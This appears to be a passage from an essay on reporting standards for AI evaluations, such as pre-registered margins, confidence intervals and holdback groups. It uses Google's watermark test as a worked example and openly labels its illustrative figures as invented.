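Researchers and governments have proposed several standards since 2025. McCaslin and colleagues' standard, STREAM, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers have a similar incentive there, because a low score suits them too. Under STREAM, developers should report the number of questions and runs, the uncertainty and the exact version of the model. They should also report what result would have proved them wrong, whether they registered this in advance, how long they had to interpret the results before launch, and any notable disagreements. For the GPT-4o update, those disagreements would have included the concerns of testers who thought the model felt slightly off.

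NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a voluntary draft guide to running and reporting benchmark tests, which the US standards agency released in January 2026. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University support the guide's advice on measuring uncertainty, sharing data and qualifying claims. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, because an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures. In their own tests of 14 models, reliability improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily.

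The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking statistical power when choosing a benchmark, but does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could therefore follow all of its recommendations and still misread a null result, reporting "no effect" when the test was too small to detect one.

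All of these proposals concentrate on benchmarks or similar tests, and they mostly don't cover live comparisons of users' ratings, like the one Google ran. Rao and colleagues cover deployed systems, but they mainly list problems, and they say best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage.

### What a credible report contains

A company should write down the margin, the main metric and the planned sample size before the test starts, and give a dated copy to someone outside the company. This takes little work and prevents most later choices that could favour a null result. A public list of planned tests would also show how many never led to a published result.

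The report should give the number of responses, the number of ratings, the estimate and its 95% interval. If the ratings are clustered, or both versions answered the same questions, the calculation has to account for that. For most cases in the table, two short sentences would have been enough to report all this.

The report should also give results by subject and by type of user, for groups chosen in advance. A bad result in one subject among many may be due to chance, so it calls for a new test before anyone treats it as proof of harm. Many of the intervals will be wide, but the company should still publish them so that a programmer or a nurse can see when nobody has yet ruled out a loss in their work.

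For some changes, the company should keep a random group of users on the old version for months. This holdback group can reveal harm that builds up slowly, such as people leaving the product. Berman and colleagues mention that some website owners already do this by continuing to show the losing design to a small sample of visitors.

A large company can measure small effects precisely even with a small holdback group. Suppose that a service gives 100 million answers a day, that users rate 1% of them, and that 1% of users don't get the intervention. The holdback group then produces 10,000 ratings a day. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from this group, because the other group is much larger. The company can detect a fall of 0.23 points from a thumbs-up share of 70% after one month, and a fall of 0.10 points after six months. Repeated ratings by the same people raise both figures somewhat.

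The company has to decide which changes to withhold from the group. If it withholds only the watermark, the comparison measures the effect of the watermark alone. If it keeps the group on the January version, the comparison measures the combined effect of a year's changes but can't show which one caused any harm.

Legal or safety requirements sometimes rule out a holdback group. Once European rules require a company to watermark its text, it can't leave 1% of European users without the watermark. But the rules included a transition period for models launched before August 2026, and Anthropic planned to add the watermark to those models over several months. Giving it to randomly chosen users first would have provided a temporary comparison group. A company also can't leave 1% of users without a filter against weapons requests, because an attacker who opened 100 accounts would have a 63% chance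 of getting at least one unfiltered account. A shadow deployment before launch can provide some of the evidence a holdback group would have.

Finally, someone outside the company should be able to check the data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. A similar programme could test the same model with and without an intervention.

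### Google's claim, rewritten

The version below rewrites in this form Dathathri and colleagues' conclusion that the watermark "causes no loss in text quality". The differences between the models and the total of about 20 million responses come from Google. The thumbs-up share, the number of ratings, the margin, the programming results and the promises are invented.

Before the test, the researchers decided to accept a fall in thumbs-up share of at most 0.5 percentage points. They sent equal random shares of Gemini queries to a model with the watermark and a model without it. Each model gave about 10 million responses, and users rated 100,000 from each model. The thumbs-up share was 70.01% with the watermark and 70.00% without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.39 points to a rise of 0.41, which is within the accepted limit. Programming responses received 2,000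 ratings per model, and their interval, from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 2.4, is too wide to show whether the watermark met the limit. The software randomized queries rather than users, so the test could not detect whether the watermark made people stop using Gemini. For the next six months, 1% of users will get no watermark, and the company will publish the comparison whatever the result. An outside statistician has the daily counts for each subject.

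This is less reassuring than the original, but customers can act on it. Someone who uses Gemini for general questions learns that any average loss in ratings is probably under 0.4 points. A software company learns that it should run its own test.

The programming result also shows how hard it is to test a small category with live ratings. If programming makes up 2% of ratings and users rate 1% of responses, testing programming alone against a margin of 0.5 points takes 672 million responses per version. A paired benchmark of programming tasks would need far fewer responses.

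### Privacy, trade secrets and delay

Most of this information doesn't threaten anyone's privacy. A table of thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts by version, day and subject contains no conversations, and the company can merge groups that are small enough to identify someone. Privacy is harder to protect when looking for ruined answers, because reviewers have to read what people wrote. Outsiders could read a sample of conversations on the company's systems, with names removed and only from users who have agreed, but those users may ask different questions from everyone else.

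Trade secrets and security are better reasons for leaving details out. Competitors can learn from the mix of subjects what customers use the product for, and attackers can use details of a filter to get around it. For sensitive details of weapons-related tests, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the developer's own report. The same could work for commercial secrets. A company can also publish the number of ratings in a test while revealing little about its total traffic, as long as it doesn't say what fraction of traffic it used.

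Testing can also delay a useful safeguard. If a filter prevents serious crimes, a month without it may do more harm than a small loss of quality. The length of a test depends mostly on the size of the service. Suppose again that users rate 1% of answers and that the true loss is zero.

| Answers a day | Share of traffic in each arm | Time to test a 0.5-point margin | Time to test a 0.1-point margin |
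| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 10% | Under 2 days | 34 days |
| 1 million | 50% | 27 days | Almost 2 years |

A large company can test a margin of half a point in the time it takes to prepare a launch. If a safeguard is urgent, the company can launch it first, announce that the effect on quality is still unknown, and publish the result later. A small company can't test tight margins this way, and a rule requiring such tests would mainly help its larger competitors.

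Strict standards might also lead companies to publish less. Google described its live test in enough detail for others to work out what it could have missed, while Anthropic gave no figures for its internal tests of the same kind of watermark. If critics examine only the companies that publish numbers, companies can avoid criticism by not publishing any. Customers and regulators could counter this by treating a report of no effect as no evidence unless it includes a sample size and an interval.
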